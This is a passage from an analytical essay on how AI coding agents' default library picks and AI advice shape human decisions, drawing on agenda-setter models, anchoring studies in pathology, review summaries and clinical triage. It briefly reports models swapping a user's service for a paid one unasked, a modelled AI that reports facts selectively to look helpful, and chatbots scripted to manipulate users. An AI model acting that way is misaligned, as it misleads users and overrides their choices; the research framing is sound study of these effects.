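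The existing project also determines some of the picks. Claude Code always chose FastAPI for the project that already used FastAPI, so we can't infer from those picks what it would choose freely. GitHub Actions has the same problem to a lesser degree. In a sample response, the agent explains its choice by noting that the project is already on GitHub, so the 93.8% is probably higher than it would be for projects stored elsewhere. Stripe is a better test, since a web application can usually work with any of several payment companies.

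A preference can also disappear with a new model. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, an older alternative to Drizzle, in 79% of its picks for this kind of library. Opus 4.5 chose Prisma in 40%, and Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Each percentage comes from at most 15 responses, but a drop from 79% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Other preferences last longer. PostgreSQL made up 58% of database picks in Amplifying's February test and 53% in its June test of a newer model.

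In real projects, coding agents seem at first to use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of a project. The five agents that wrote them, all for established public projects, imported 3,988 different external libraries, whereas no model in the earlier experiment used more than 39. Twist and Zhang conclude that richer project context and greater autonomy encourage agents to use a wider range.

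But the range may come mostly from the projects. Although 29.5% of the pull requests imported a library, only 1.3% added a new one to the project's list of dependencies. The other pull requests that imported a library mostly used one that came with Python or another language, or one that somebody had already installed. A choice that somebody has already made can't reveal the agent's preference. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents follow existing code even when it goes against their default.

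The new dependencies also varied, with 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 additions. This is the best evidence against the view that agents always choose the same few tools. But much of the variety came from a few pull requests that created new projects and so added many libraries at once, and the people who assigned the work may have named some of the libraries. The tasks also differed between pull requests, so the data can't show whether an agent would add the same library again given the same request.

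### Are these just sensible picks?

A model's pick can be both a good choice and a preference. PostgreSQL, Stripe and NumPy may be popular because they are good, and an experienced engineer might choose them too. The same is probably true of many of Claude Code's picks. The argument would be weaker if evidence showed that models depart from the best option so rarely that their preferences add nothing to good advice.

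How well an option fits the task doesn't explain many of the choices in the experiments, such as GPT-4o-mini writing a trading platform in a language it ranks fifth, or a model replacing a free service with a paid one when asked to fix a bug. It also doesn't easily explain why models choose differently from each other. In Zhang and colleagues' email marketing scenario, 80.4% of GPT-4o's programs sent messages directly through SMTP, the standard protocol for email, compared with 19.7% of Llama 3.1's. Either one approach was clearly better for these requests and at least one model often missed it, or the approaches were about equally good and the models chose differently out of habit.

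The defence is stronger if it includes the model's own skill. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues define a library's AI coding proficiency as the degree to which a given model can use it to produce good code. They tested six models on 170 Python libraries in 61 scenarios. For one task with map data, they asked GPT-4o to write the program once with GDAL and once with Shapely, a similar library. The GDAL program scored 90.28 out of 100 for quality, while the Shapely program scored 48.83 and had syntax errors that kept it from running.

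That example is more extreme than usual. When the researchers repeated the two prompts, the gap was at most about 20%, and only 11.17% of the pairs of competing libraries they compared differed significantly. But such a gap gives a developer a good reason to accept the model's favourite. If GPT-4o will write all her map code, she may be better off with GDAL even if she would prefer Shapely for code she writes herself.

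Skill might also justify some of the unneeded NumPy imports, since a model that has seen NumPy in so many programs may make fewer mistakes with it than with a less common alternative. This justification is weaker for the trading platform. A Python program that runs is better than a C++ program that doesn't, but the user asked for short delays, which are harder to achieve in Python.

The advantage also depends on which model is used. In the same tests, which of two competing libraries worked better often differed between models. A team that picks a library because its current model handles it well could lose that advantage when it switches models, but it would still have the library in its code.

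We don't know how often a model picks a library because it is skilled with it. High skill with GDAL doesn't show that a model chooses GDAL when the request leaves the library open. To find out, a researcher could let a model choose freely and compare its picks with the quality of its code for each candidate. If it usually picked the library it wrote the best code with, skill would be a plausible explanation. Twist and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't always pick that library, since the models they tested made picks that didn't even follow the models' own recommendations.

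### Training data, steering and aims

It is much harder to tell from a model's output whether a preference comes from its training data or from deliberate steering. Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of the 15 scenarios in which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service, which could suggest steering. But Llama 3.1, which comes from Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon, and Meta has no obvious reason to promote a competitor. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, yet neither of the two OpenAI models preferred Microsoft as the replacement when it changed a user's service.

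Models from different companies tended to use similar libraries, which is also some evidence against steering. Twist and colleagues compared how often eight models from six companies used each library on the benchmark tasks. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. We would expect less agreement if each company had steered its model towards its own partners. Shared training data could explain the similarity, but so could the libraries' fit to the tasks, which were the same for every model. For the open-ended projects, most of the correlations were not significant.

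Training data don't seem to fully explain these preferences either, at least if we use an option's popularity to estimate how often it appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Microsoft's Azure 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the cloud hosting code in their tests used it. Market share is only a rough guide to how much public code uses a service, so this doesn't rule out training data as the cause. Twist and colleagues make a similar argument about Python, which didn't have the most contributors of any language on GitHub until 2024. They suspect that model developers included extra Python in the training data or encouraged it in later training. A company could do that to make its model better at coding, without meaning to influence anyone's choice of language.

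This makes it harder to distinguish the effects of training data from steering. If Google trained Gemini on many good examples of code that uses Google's services, the model would learn to favour those services whether or not anyone at Google intended it. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but say they can't identify the source without access to the training data. Ong and Vikati face the same problem with the move from Prisma to Drizzle. They attribute the move to more recent training data, but they also say that the three models share the same base training data, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. A company could compare its own model's picks before and after each stage of training, or remove some of the examples and retrain the model.

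A goal-like aim should leave a different pattern. If GPT-4o-mini were trying to spread Python, we would expect it to recommend Python when asked for advice and to keep using it when told to consider alternatives. It did neither. Replaced services were also sensitive to instructions. On a smaller set of prompts that Zhang and colleagues had chosen to include many replacements, the models changed the service in about 30% of responses. An instruction to use the original service reduced this to about 10%. (A request to be fair and objective had the opposite effect, raising it to about 44%.)

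These results fit a habit better than an aim, because a single added sentence often changes the outcome. But they are weak evidence about today's agents, which can work on a task for hours and have more opportunity to pursue an aim. A researcher could run a better test by asking for PostgreSQL in some runs and MongoDB in others, blocking the installation of the requested database each time, and comparing how hard the agent tries to get around the block. If the two blocks were equally easy to get around, more effort for PostgreSQL would be a reason to suspect an aim.

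## Why the right to refuse is weaker than the right to choose

A model's habit of proposing PostgreSQL can affect which database people use, even when they would prefer another and are free to refuse. A user who refuses is left with her fallback, meaning whatever she gets without the proposal, and that may be worse than a proposal she doesn't much like. Whoever chooses what to propose therefore has *proposal power*, which is control over outcomes even when others can say no.

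### The agenda-setter model

The standard account of proposal power comes from research on local referendums. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official, the setter, who proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Voters can't propose their own budget, so they compare the setter's proposal only with this fallback. The setter knows what voters want and proposes the largest budget that a majority will approve.

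One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters approve any new bridge that leaves them better off than the old one does, so the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper project.

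Romer and Rosenthal also derived a prediction about school budgets in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on its spending in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 should now spend more, because their voters face a worse fallback. (They were still developing the test when they published.)

The veto bargaining model also applies outside elections. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) lists a salesperson and a customer among the pairs it fits, and we can apply it to an AI system and its user in the same way. We can place the options on a line, with the user's ideal at 0 and distance from 0 measuring how much she dislikes an option. The AI proposes 5. She could do the work herself and get 0, but the time and effort would be as bad for her as accepting an option at 6. So she accepts 5, although she would have preferred 1, 2, 3 or 4, which the AI didn't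 offer.

If the cost of doing the work herself falls to 2, she refuses 5 and gets 0. In general, if $c$ is that cost, she accepts a proposal $x$ when

$$|x| \le c.$$

So $c$ limits how far an accepted proposal can be from what she wants. Making the fallback easier to use reduces the proposer's power, even if the proposals stay the same.

### A proposer without a strategy

Romer and Rosenthal's setter works out the most that voters will accept and proposes it. A model can have proposal power without being strategic in this way. The table compares a strategic proposer, who wants the highest number the user will accept, with a model that always proposes 5.

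| Cost of doing the work oneself | Outcome with a strategic proposer | Outcome with a model that always proposes 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the user's fallback is poor, a model that makes suggestions out of habit moves the outcome almost as far as one that makes them strategically, or at least in the same direction. The habitual model does less damage when she depends on it heavily, because it doesn't exploit that. It also loses all its influence once she can easily do without it, whereas the strategic model would change its proposal to 2 and keep some influence.

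The evidence on model preferences fits a habit better than an aim, so the last column probably describes today's assistants better. Training a model on users' acceptances, as Cursor does, would tend to pull its proposals towards 0, since users are most likely to accept what they already want. To turn the model into a strategic proposer, the company would also have to reward it for getting a particular option accepted, for example because a database vendor paid a commission.

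Whether the proposer is strategic matters even more when the user can't judge the proposal. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, give an example in which each available option is worth $x$ to the proposer and $2-x$ to the person who must respond. The values of $x$ are random, with an average of 1, so an option picked at random is worth 1 to her on average. But suppose that the proposer picks his favorite of $K$ options and she can't evaluate it. The average value of $x$ for his pick is

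$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{K}.$$

With three options this is about 1.83, and she still gains a little by accepting. With four it is about 2.08, so she should refuse everything he proposes, even though about 86% of the individual options would benefit her.

Distrust still hurts both sides when she can sometimes check a proposal. In a version with eight options and a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides 84% of the time, but she accepts only 34% of proposals. Both would do better if he let chance pick the option.

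A model that suggests PostgreSQL out of habit isn't choosing at random, but it isn't trying to exploit the user either. A developer who knows nothing about databases therefore has a decent reason to accept the suggestion, though she would have less reason if she learned that it earned a commission. A model without a strategy may get more of its preferences accepted, because users have less reason to be suspicious.

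### Making refusal cheaper

An agent's proposal power grows after the installation because its work gets harder to undo with time. A developer who wants MongoDB and rates PostgreSQL at 5 will replace it while switching takes 2 points of effort, but not once it takes 6. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility amounts to an easy fallback, provided it lasts until the developer notices what she wants to reverse.

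Users can also ask again, which voters in a single referendum can't do. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that when offers are repeated, someone with a veto may reject proposals she prefers to the fallback to draw out better ones. A chatbot user is in an even stronger position because she can name an option herself. If she types "use MongoDB instead", the assistant will usually comply. This is the main way the agenda-setter model exaggerates an assistant's power. The agenda-setter model applies most directly to users who don't know what to ask for, or don't realise there is anything to ask about.

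### The AI system as a consultant

A proposer can also influence a decision by choosing what the user learns about her options. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI system as a consultant whose client can veto any action that affects her. The consultant may know things the client doesn't, and its training makes it behave as though it had preferences. Unlike a setter, who cares about what the voters approve, the AI in this model has preferences only about the conversation, such as how helpful its answer appears, and is indifferent to what the client does afterwards.

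The paper proposes a framework rather than a general theorem. Its main result is a worked example in which an AI that says only true things is worth nothing to a fully rational client. She is choosing between product A, which is always worth 0 to her, and product B, which may have both, one or neither of two features. B is worth 2 if it has both features and −1 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. Without advice she should buy A, because B is worth −0.25 on average.

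The AI knows both features but has room to report only one. Its reward is the amount by which the report, taken at face value, would improve her expected result. Reporting a missing feature earns nothing, since she would buy A anyway. Reporting a feature that B does have appears to help, because B is then worth 0.5 on average if the other feature is still a coin toss. So the AI reports a feature that is present whenever there is one. A rational client realises this and learns only that B doesn't lack both. Three combinations remain, and B's expected value is

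$$\frac{1}{3}(2)+\frac{2}{3}(-1)=0.$$

This is what A is worth, so the advice hasn't helped her. Other true advice of the same length could have helped. The advice would be worth 0.25 to her on average if the AI always reported the first feature, and 0.5 if it reported a missing feature whenever there was one.

The value is exactly zero only because of the numbers in the example, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the problem by judging satisfaction only after the user has acted. But the example still shows why a veto offers limited protection, since the client can refuse B as often as she likes without learning about the other feature.

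In another example from the same paper, a user requests an email from an assistant that avoids humor unless the user insists. She thinks she must choose between a funny email and a professional one, and she slightly prefers the funny one, so she exaggerates how much she wants humor. The assistant could have written a fully professional email with some jokes, which she would have liked best, but her exaggerated request leads it to write something else. Asking again works less well when the user doesn't know what is available.

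### One acceptance, many choices

A single proposal can contain many choices. An agent that adds a database also chooses a library to connect to it, names for the tables, and a way to handle failed connections. The developer accepts or rejects the result as a whole.

Suppose the work contains twelve independent choices, and each matches what she would have wanted with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all twelve match is

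$$0.9^{12}\approx 0.28.$$

So even with a model that is right about her wishes nine times out of ten, she will usually accept at least one thing she wouldn't have chosen. (Real choices are often related, since a database limits which libraries make sense. If the matches tend to occur together, the chance that they all match is higher, though it can't exceed 0.9.)

It can still be reasonable to accept the whole. On average, 1.2 of the twelve choices are mismatched. If she loses 1 unit of value from each mismatch and 6 from doing everything herself, accepting is clearly better. If she also loses 0.1 by checking a choice and 0.5 by changing one, then checking all twelve loses her 1.2, while fixing the mismatches saves her only 0.6 on average ($1.2 \times 0.5$), so a careful, rational developer would leave them in.

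The calculation changes if one choice matters much more than the others. If she would lose 10 by using the wrong database, checking that choice alone takes 0.1 and saves 0.95 on average. She should check the database and ignore the table names. But she has to know which of the twelve choices are important, and that may not be obvious from the finished work.

Bundling can also get a user to accept an option she would have refused by itself. She might reject an unwanted library if the agent proposed it separately, but keep it when removing it would mean rewriting code that already works. In politics, agenda setters can bundle on purpose, and *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) finds that they benefit from linking unrelated policy issues. A coding agent has a more practical reason to bundle, because a program won't run until somebody has settled all the choices it depends on.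 A written plan is also a bundle, but its choices are easier to separate, which is consistent with users rejecting plans far more often than permission prompts.

### Is acceptance a form of consent?

Someone might object that the user could have refused. She knew the agent would make choices for her, and she wanted to save time. People delegate to plumbers and accountants in the same way, and we don't usually say that a plumber who picks the pipe fittings has taken a decision away from the householder.

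Delegation can certainly be the right decision. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, a user has to choose between two styles for an email. The right style is worth 5 to her and the wrong one −10. Thinking carefully costs 4 and always reveals the right style, so it leaves her with 1. Asking an AI costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, for an expected result of

$$0.9(5)+0.1(-10)-1=2.5.$$

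She is better off asking the AI, even though she now sends the wrong style one time in ten.

Real delegation has drawbacks that this example leaves out. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that left them to write the code or adapt general examples. The agent improved accuracy on the initial task but harmed the students' understanding of their code, and it didn't improve accuracy when they extended the program. Students preferred the agent anyway. Their weaker understanding would probably make the agent's choices harder to replace, so delegating now can increase the agent's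 proposal power later.

The objection is right about choices that the user knowingly left open. A developer who writes "add a database, I don't mind which" has consented to PostgreSQL. She might have picked something else if the agent had asked her, but she decided the question wasn't worth her time.

The right to refuse is much weaker for choices that the developer never saw. An agent that adds a database may also decide whether deleting a customer's account deletes the customer's past orders. If the developer doesn't realise that this question exists, she can't express a view about it by accepting the code. Broad instructions do cover some unseen choices, because anyone who delegates a large task expects not to hear about every detail. A sensible test is whether she would have wanted the agent to ask. She probably would for the customer's orders, but almost certainly not for the name of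 a helper function.

Consent also doesn't remove the model's influence. The user who accepted 5 chose freely and was better off than if she had done the work herself. The outcome was still 5 instead of 0 because the model proposed 5. Her consent may settle whether anyone wronged her, but not whose preference the result reflects.

### Turning hidden choices into questions

If the main problem is choices that users never see, an assistant could show them those choices before it writes any code. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues built Aporia, an experimental assistant that does this (*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, 2026). The programmer types in a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, five at a time. For an academic conference management system, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Each question comes with arguments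 for both answers and links to relevant code. Aporia saves the answers in an editable list, writes tests for each one, and implements the feature when the programmer says she is ready.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, spent 25 minutes with Aporia and 25 with Claude Code, adding a feature to a conference system. Both assistants used the same underlying model. The programmers made 2.99 times as many active decisions with Aporia, and nine said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

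Afterwards, without looking at the code, the participants described the rules they had implemented, such as who could see which parts of a submitted paper. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described conflicted with what the program did, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. Participants described 10 or 11 rules on average, so they held a little over one mistaken belief each with Claude Code and about one for every two people with Aporia. When asked about their Claude Code session, seven participants expressed doubts about their design, and one said they had not been careful enough when approving the plan.

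These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Aporia reduced the model's influence. A programmer can correctly describe a rule that is in the code only because the model suggested it. The closest measure of unseen choices is the number of rules in the code that participants left out of their descriptions, which averaged 1.71 with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. The count of decisions is also somewhat subjective, because the researchers divided participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand.

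The questions also had drawbacks. Four participants found some of them irrelevant, and one of the four called them "too detailed" or "too obvious" at various points. Three had difficulty changing direction partway through a task, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Most didn't always engage with the tests meant to help them check the result. On a standard questionnaire, participants reported no significant difference in workload between the assistants, so the extra decisions didn't seem to make the work much harder, at least in a 25-minute session on a task chosen for its many open questions. Many participants said they would want Aporia when they were unsure of their goals or the task was critical, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

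A yes-or-no question can also work as a proposal. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, which is hardly different from approving a plan without reading it. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but agreed to it after learning from Aporia that the existing code already had one. The model also still determines which questions programmers see. They could add their own decisions to Aporia's list, but only about issues they had already thought of.

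## How strongly AI advice pulls human judgement

People can also follow a proposal part of the way. Suppose a pathologist estimates from a tissue image that 30% of the cells are tumour cells. An AI system then suggests 50%, and after seeing that she settles on 40%. The proposal moved her answer by ten percentage points, but software that counts acceptances would record a rejection because she didn't enter the number the system proposed.

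Psychologists measure this kind of influence with the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that her final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{first}}{\text{advice}-\text{first}}.$$

For the pathologist, the weight is $(40-30)/(50-30)=0.5$. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it has a weight of 1. If the pathologist moved away from the advice, for example by answering 20, her weight would be negative. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave such cases out.

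The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. If ten pathologists start at 30 and the AI suggests 50, their average weight is 0.5 whether all ten move to 40 or five move to 50 and five stay at 30.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of how far people move towards advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people typically move about 30% of the way. For advice from algorithms, Logg and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 45%, and Pálfi and colleagues (2022) found about 54% among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI support. The tasks differed, so these figures don't prove that people trust software more than they trust each other.

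A high weight on advice does not by itself show anchoring. The idea of anchoring goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), who showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's later estimates towards it. A pathologist who gave higher estimates after noticing a high number on a parking ticket would be anchored, since the ticket contains no information about the tissue. An AI system's estimate usually does contain some, so she should move somewhat towards it. To judge whether she moved too far, we need to know how far she should have moved.

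### How much weight is reasonable

Suppose that the pathologist's errors and the AI's are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of her errors and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance of the AI's. If she gives the advice a weight of $w$, the variance of her final error is

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_p^2+w^2\sigma_a^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

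$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_a^2}.$$

If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight for the AI's advice is 0.5, and her typical error falls by about 29%. If her typical error is 15 points and the AI's is 10, the best weight is $225/325\approx 0.69$. So a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake, and a lower one can be. In the second example, a weight of 0.3 gives her a typical error of 10.9 points, so she would do better to copy the AI's number.

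The answer changes if the AI has a consistent lean. Suppose its estimates run $B$ points too high on average, while hers are still unbiased. The best weight is then

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_a^2+B^2}.$$

If her typical error, the AI's random error and the lean are all 10 points, the best weight is one third. But if she doesn't know about the lean, she may give the advice a weight of one half, which would be right for an unbiased system. Her answers will then be 5 points too high on average, and so will her colleagues' answers if they use the same system and give it the same weight. A model's lean can therefore affect decisions even when people have sensible reasons to use its advice and are not anchored by it.

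The sign of anchoring is that good and bad advice pull a person's judgement equally. Someone who can tell good advice from bad should give the bad advice less weight, but someone who can't has to weigh both the same, so an equal pull isn't necessarily a bias.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues looked for anchoring in a routine pathology task. They asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the same experts estimated the percentages again, this time with an AI system's predictions on screen. In both rounds, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

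The average weight of advice was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale uses absolute distances, so an expert who moves away from the advice still scores above 0. For example, an expert who goes from 30 to 20 when the AI predicts 50 scores 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55.

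The AI's advice pulled the experts' judgement whether it would help or harm. The weight of the AI's prediction in the regression was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but they didn't disregard its advice, and Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring.

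This evidence is weaker than it looks because no group judged the images a second time without the AI. Suppose the true percentage is 40, the AI predicts 50, and an expert first answers 20. Two weeks later she looks again, ignores the AI and answers 40. Her weight of advice is $(40-20)/(50-20)\approx 0.67$, even though she moved towards the AI's prediction only because she moved towards the truth. This is especially likely to happen when the AI's prediction is better than the first estimate, since those cases include many in which the first estimate was unusually bad. All of the weights therefore probably overstate the AI's influence, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 may partly reflect the second look.

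The experts did make some use of the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A second look alone shouldn't reduce error that much, unless practice in the first round helped.

The experts also gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure, at 0.48 compared with 0.41. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, because people with less time to think rely more on whatever they are shown. But the countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate, and people who are less accurate should give advice more weight. If the best weight was 0.5 without the countdown, the increase in their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points would raise it to about 0.56. The observed increase of 0.07 is about the same size, so the experts may simply have responded sensibly to having less time.

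Small shifts can matter in this task because a sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and a wrong estimate can lead to a misleading test result. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29, the change went the other way. Although the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, slightly more of the changes across the threshold were harmful than helpful. The 7% understates how often bad advice misled experts, because the 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right.

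More experienced experts relied on the AI less. For each step up a four-step scale, from under five years in the field to over 15, the weight they gave the AI's advice was about 0.06 lower. That is appropriate if the experienced experts were more accurate, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it could also lead them to neglect good advice.

### Reading the AI summary first

Varying the order in which people read material is a better test for anchoring. Two people who read the same material in different orders end up with the same information, so the order shouldn't affect their conclusions.

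Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran this test with Amazon's AI-generated summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, then again after an AI summary and again after four customer reviews. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned whether each participant saw the summary or the reviews first. They also made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing the judgements in Amazon's text, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up".

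The estimates imply that a summary moved people's attitude to the product about 0.89 points in the summary's direction when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.39 points when they read it after. Some of that drop is reasonable, because people who have already read four reviews have less to learn from a summary. But the reviews had about as much influence when read second as when read first. Adding up the two changes, people who read the summary first ended up roughly half a point closer to it than people who read the same text in the other order, which is hard to explain as sensible updating.

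Most of this effect came from negative summaries. When the summary came first, a negative one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. One reason may be that the seller's description had already made a good impression, which left little room for ratings to rise.

The averages don't show that in about half of all cases, the summary left the participant's attitude rating unchanged. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants followed the reviews more than the summary, so a summary's early advantage doesn't mean it will have more influence than the reviews.

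Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. We therefore can't measure influence by asking users whether they relied on the AI.

Unlike real shoppers, participants in this experiment spent no money and stopped to rate the product after each paragraph. Real summaries should also agree with their source reviews more often than these did. The result still applies to other proposals, because a developer who asks an assistant to recommend a database before she has read about any is in the same position as the shopper who sees the summary first.

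### Recommendations to clinicians

Hospital and court records, like code editor logs, don't show what the person would have decided without the recommendation. A researcher needs comparable decisions made without the advice, such as those from before the system was in use, though other things may have changed at the same time.

An experiment can compare people's decisions with and without AI advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online study in which 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training read about mental health crises and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions showed no bias without AI advice, but when a biased system made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often if the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man.

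This is clearer evidence of influence than the pathology experiment, because decisions made without the advice didn't show the bias. Participants also adopted the system's bias, not just its random errors, and clinical training didn't prevent this. But the stakes are higher in real emergencies, and the people who handle them can ask questions that participants in an online study can't.

The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the biased system gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending what to do, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. A flag contains no option to accept, so readers have to work out for themselves what the information means for the decision, and that may be enough to keep them using their own judgement. This approach would be harder to use in a coding agent, which has to install some database before the program will run.

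### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people anchor on what they see first, one remedy is to make them decide before they see the advice. The pathologist would have to enter her 30 before the AI's 50 appeared. She could then compare the two numbers and would at least notice that they differed.

Deciding first and delaying the advice are both types of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people before they can accept a suggestion automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which much of the later research on AI advice cites, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. It helped people more if they were high in *need for cognition*, the inclination to take on effortful thinking. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier research also found that such people make better decisions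 with AI support than others do. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people who make the worst decisions with AI support.

Later results are mixed. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that nobody had explored how these methods would affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants, who received biased AI recommendations while judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the three reduced the bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. Replacing recommendations with flags had worked for a similar decision, so changing the advice may be more effective than asking people to think harder about it.

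*Cognitive forcing* covers many designs, so one failure doesn't discredit them all. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a version in which the AI proposed a solution but explained only part of it. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made participants less likely to rely on incorrect suggestions. This is encouraging, but participants saw the AI's solution from the start, so the experiments didn't test having people decide before they see it.

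Requiring effort can backfire when it falls only on people who disagree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong. This requirement made agreeing the easiest way to finish, and it left people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong figures. Beck and colleagues varied the effort of disagreeing deliberately, whereas the effort of refusing had varied little across the studies of defaults that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled.

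Deciding first avoids this problem, because everyone does the extra work whether or not they agree with the AI. But Beck and colleagues' other results suggest that making people care may not be easy. Paying participants for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than anything else measured, and sceptics were better at finding errors.

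A first decision can also become an anchor. A pathologist who has committed to an estimate of 30 may be reluctant to move, even if the AI is more accurate than she is. In the example with typical errors of 15 and 10 points, a procedure that cut the weight she gives the AI's advice from 0.7 to 0.3 would reduce its influence but make her estimates worse. The remedy makes most sense where people give advice too much weight, or where the system has a bias they can't see.

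Writing down a choice before asking an assistant also assumes that the person knows enough to choose. A developer who has used several databases can do this, but someone who has never used one can only guess, and she would be right to abandon her guess when better advice arrives.

Warnings may be an easier remedy to use in conversation, where there is often no single moment of decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested them with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The conversations included scripted attempts at manipulation, such as favouring a particular brand. Without any help, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of the attempt reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other results.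 With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

The 71.7% figure, like an acceptance rate, doesn't measure influence. The 18-point drop is more useful, though it measures the effect of the warning and could include people who rejected a good option just because it carried a warning. Participants could also flag manipulative messages themselves, but 80% never did. The warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation.

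Biased advice can affect people's judgement after they stop receiving it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants judged from the colour of cells whether a patient had a disease. Most groups classified 60 samples with an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it, to test whether they had picked up its bias. A warning about the AI's errors reduced how much of the bias they picked up. If people carry a system's bias into decisions they make alone, asking them to decide before seeing its advice may not remove its influence. For the same reason, a regular user's unaided choice may be an unreliable baseline for measuring that influence.

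## How suggested wording changes what people write and think

A pathologist's estimate is a single number, so it is easy to see how far an AI system's advice has moved it. A suggested sentence can change several things at once. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that a new tablet makes her dizzy, and an AI assistant drafts the reply "Dizziness is common in the first weeks and usually passes." The doctor would have asked the patient to come in for a blood pressure check, but sends the draft instead. The draft has changed the doctor's reply, and it may also change the doctor's opinion, making her less worried the next time somebody reports dizziness. The patient sees only the finished message and stays at home because she believes her doctor isn't concerned.

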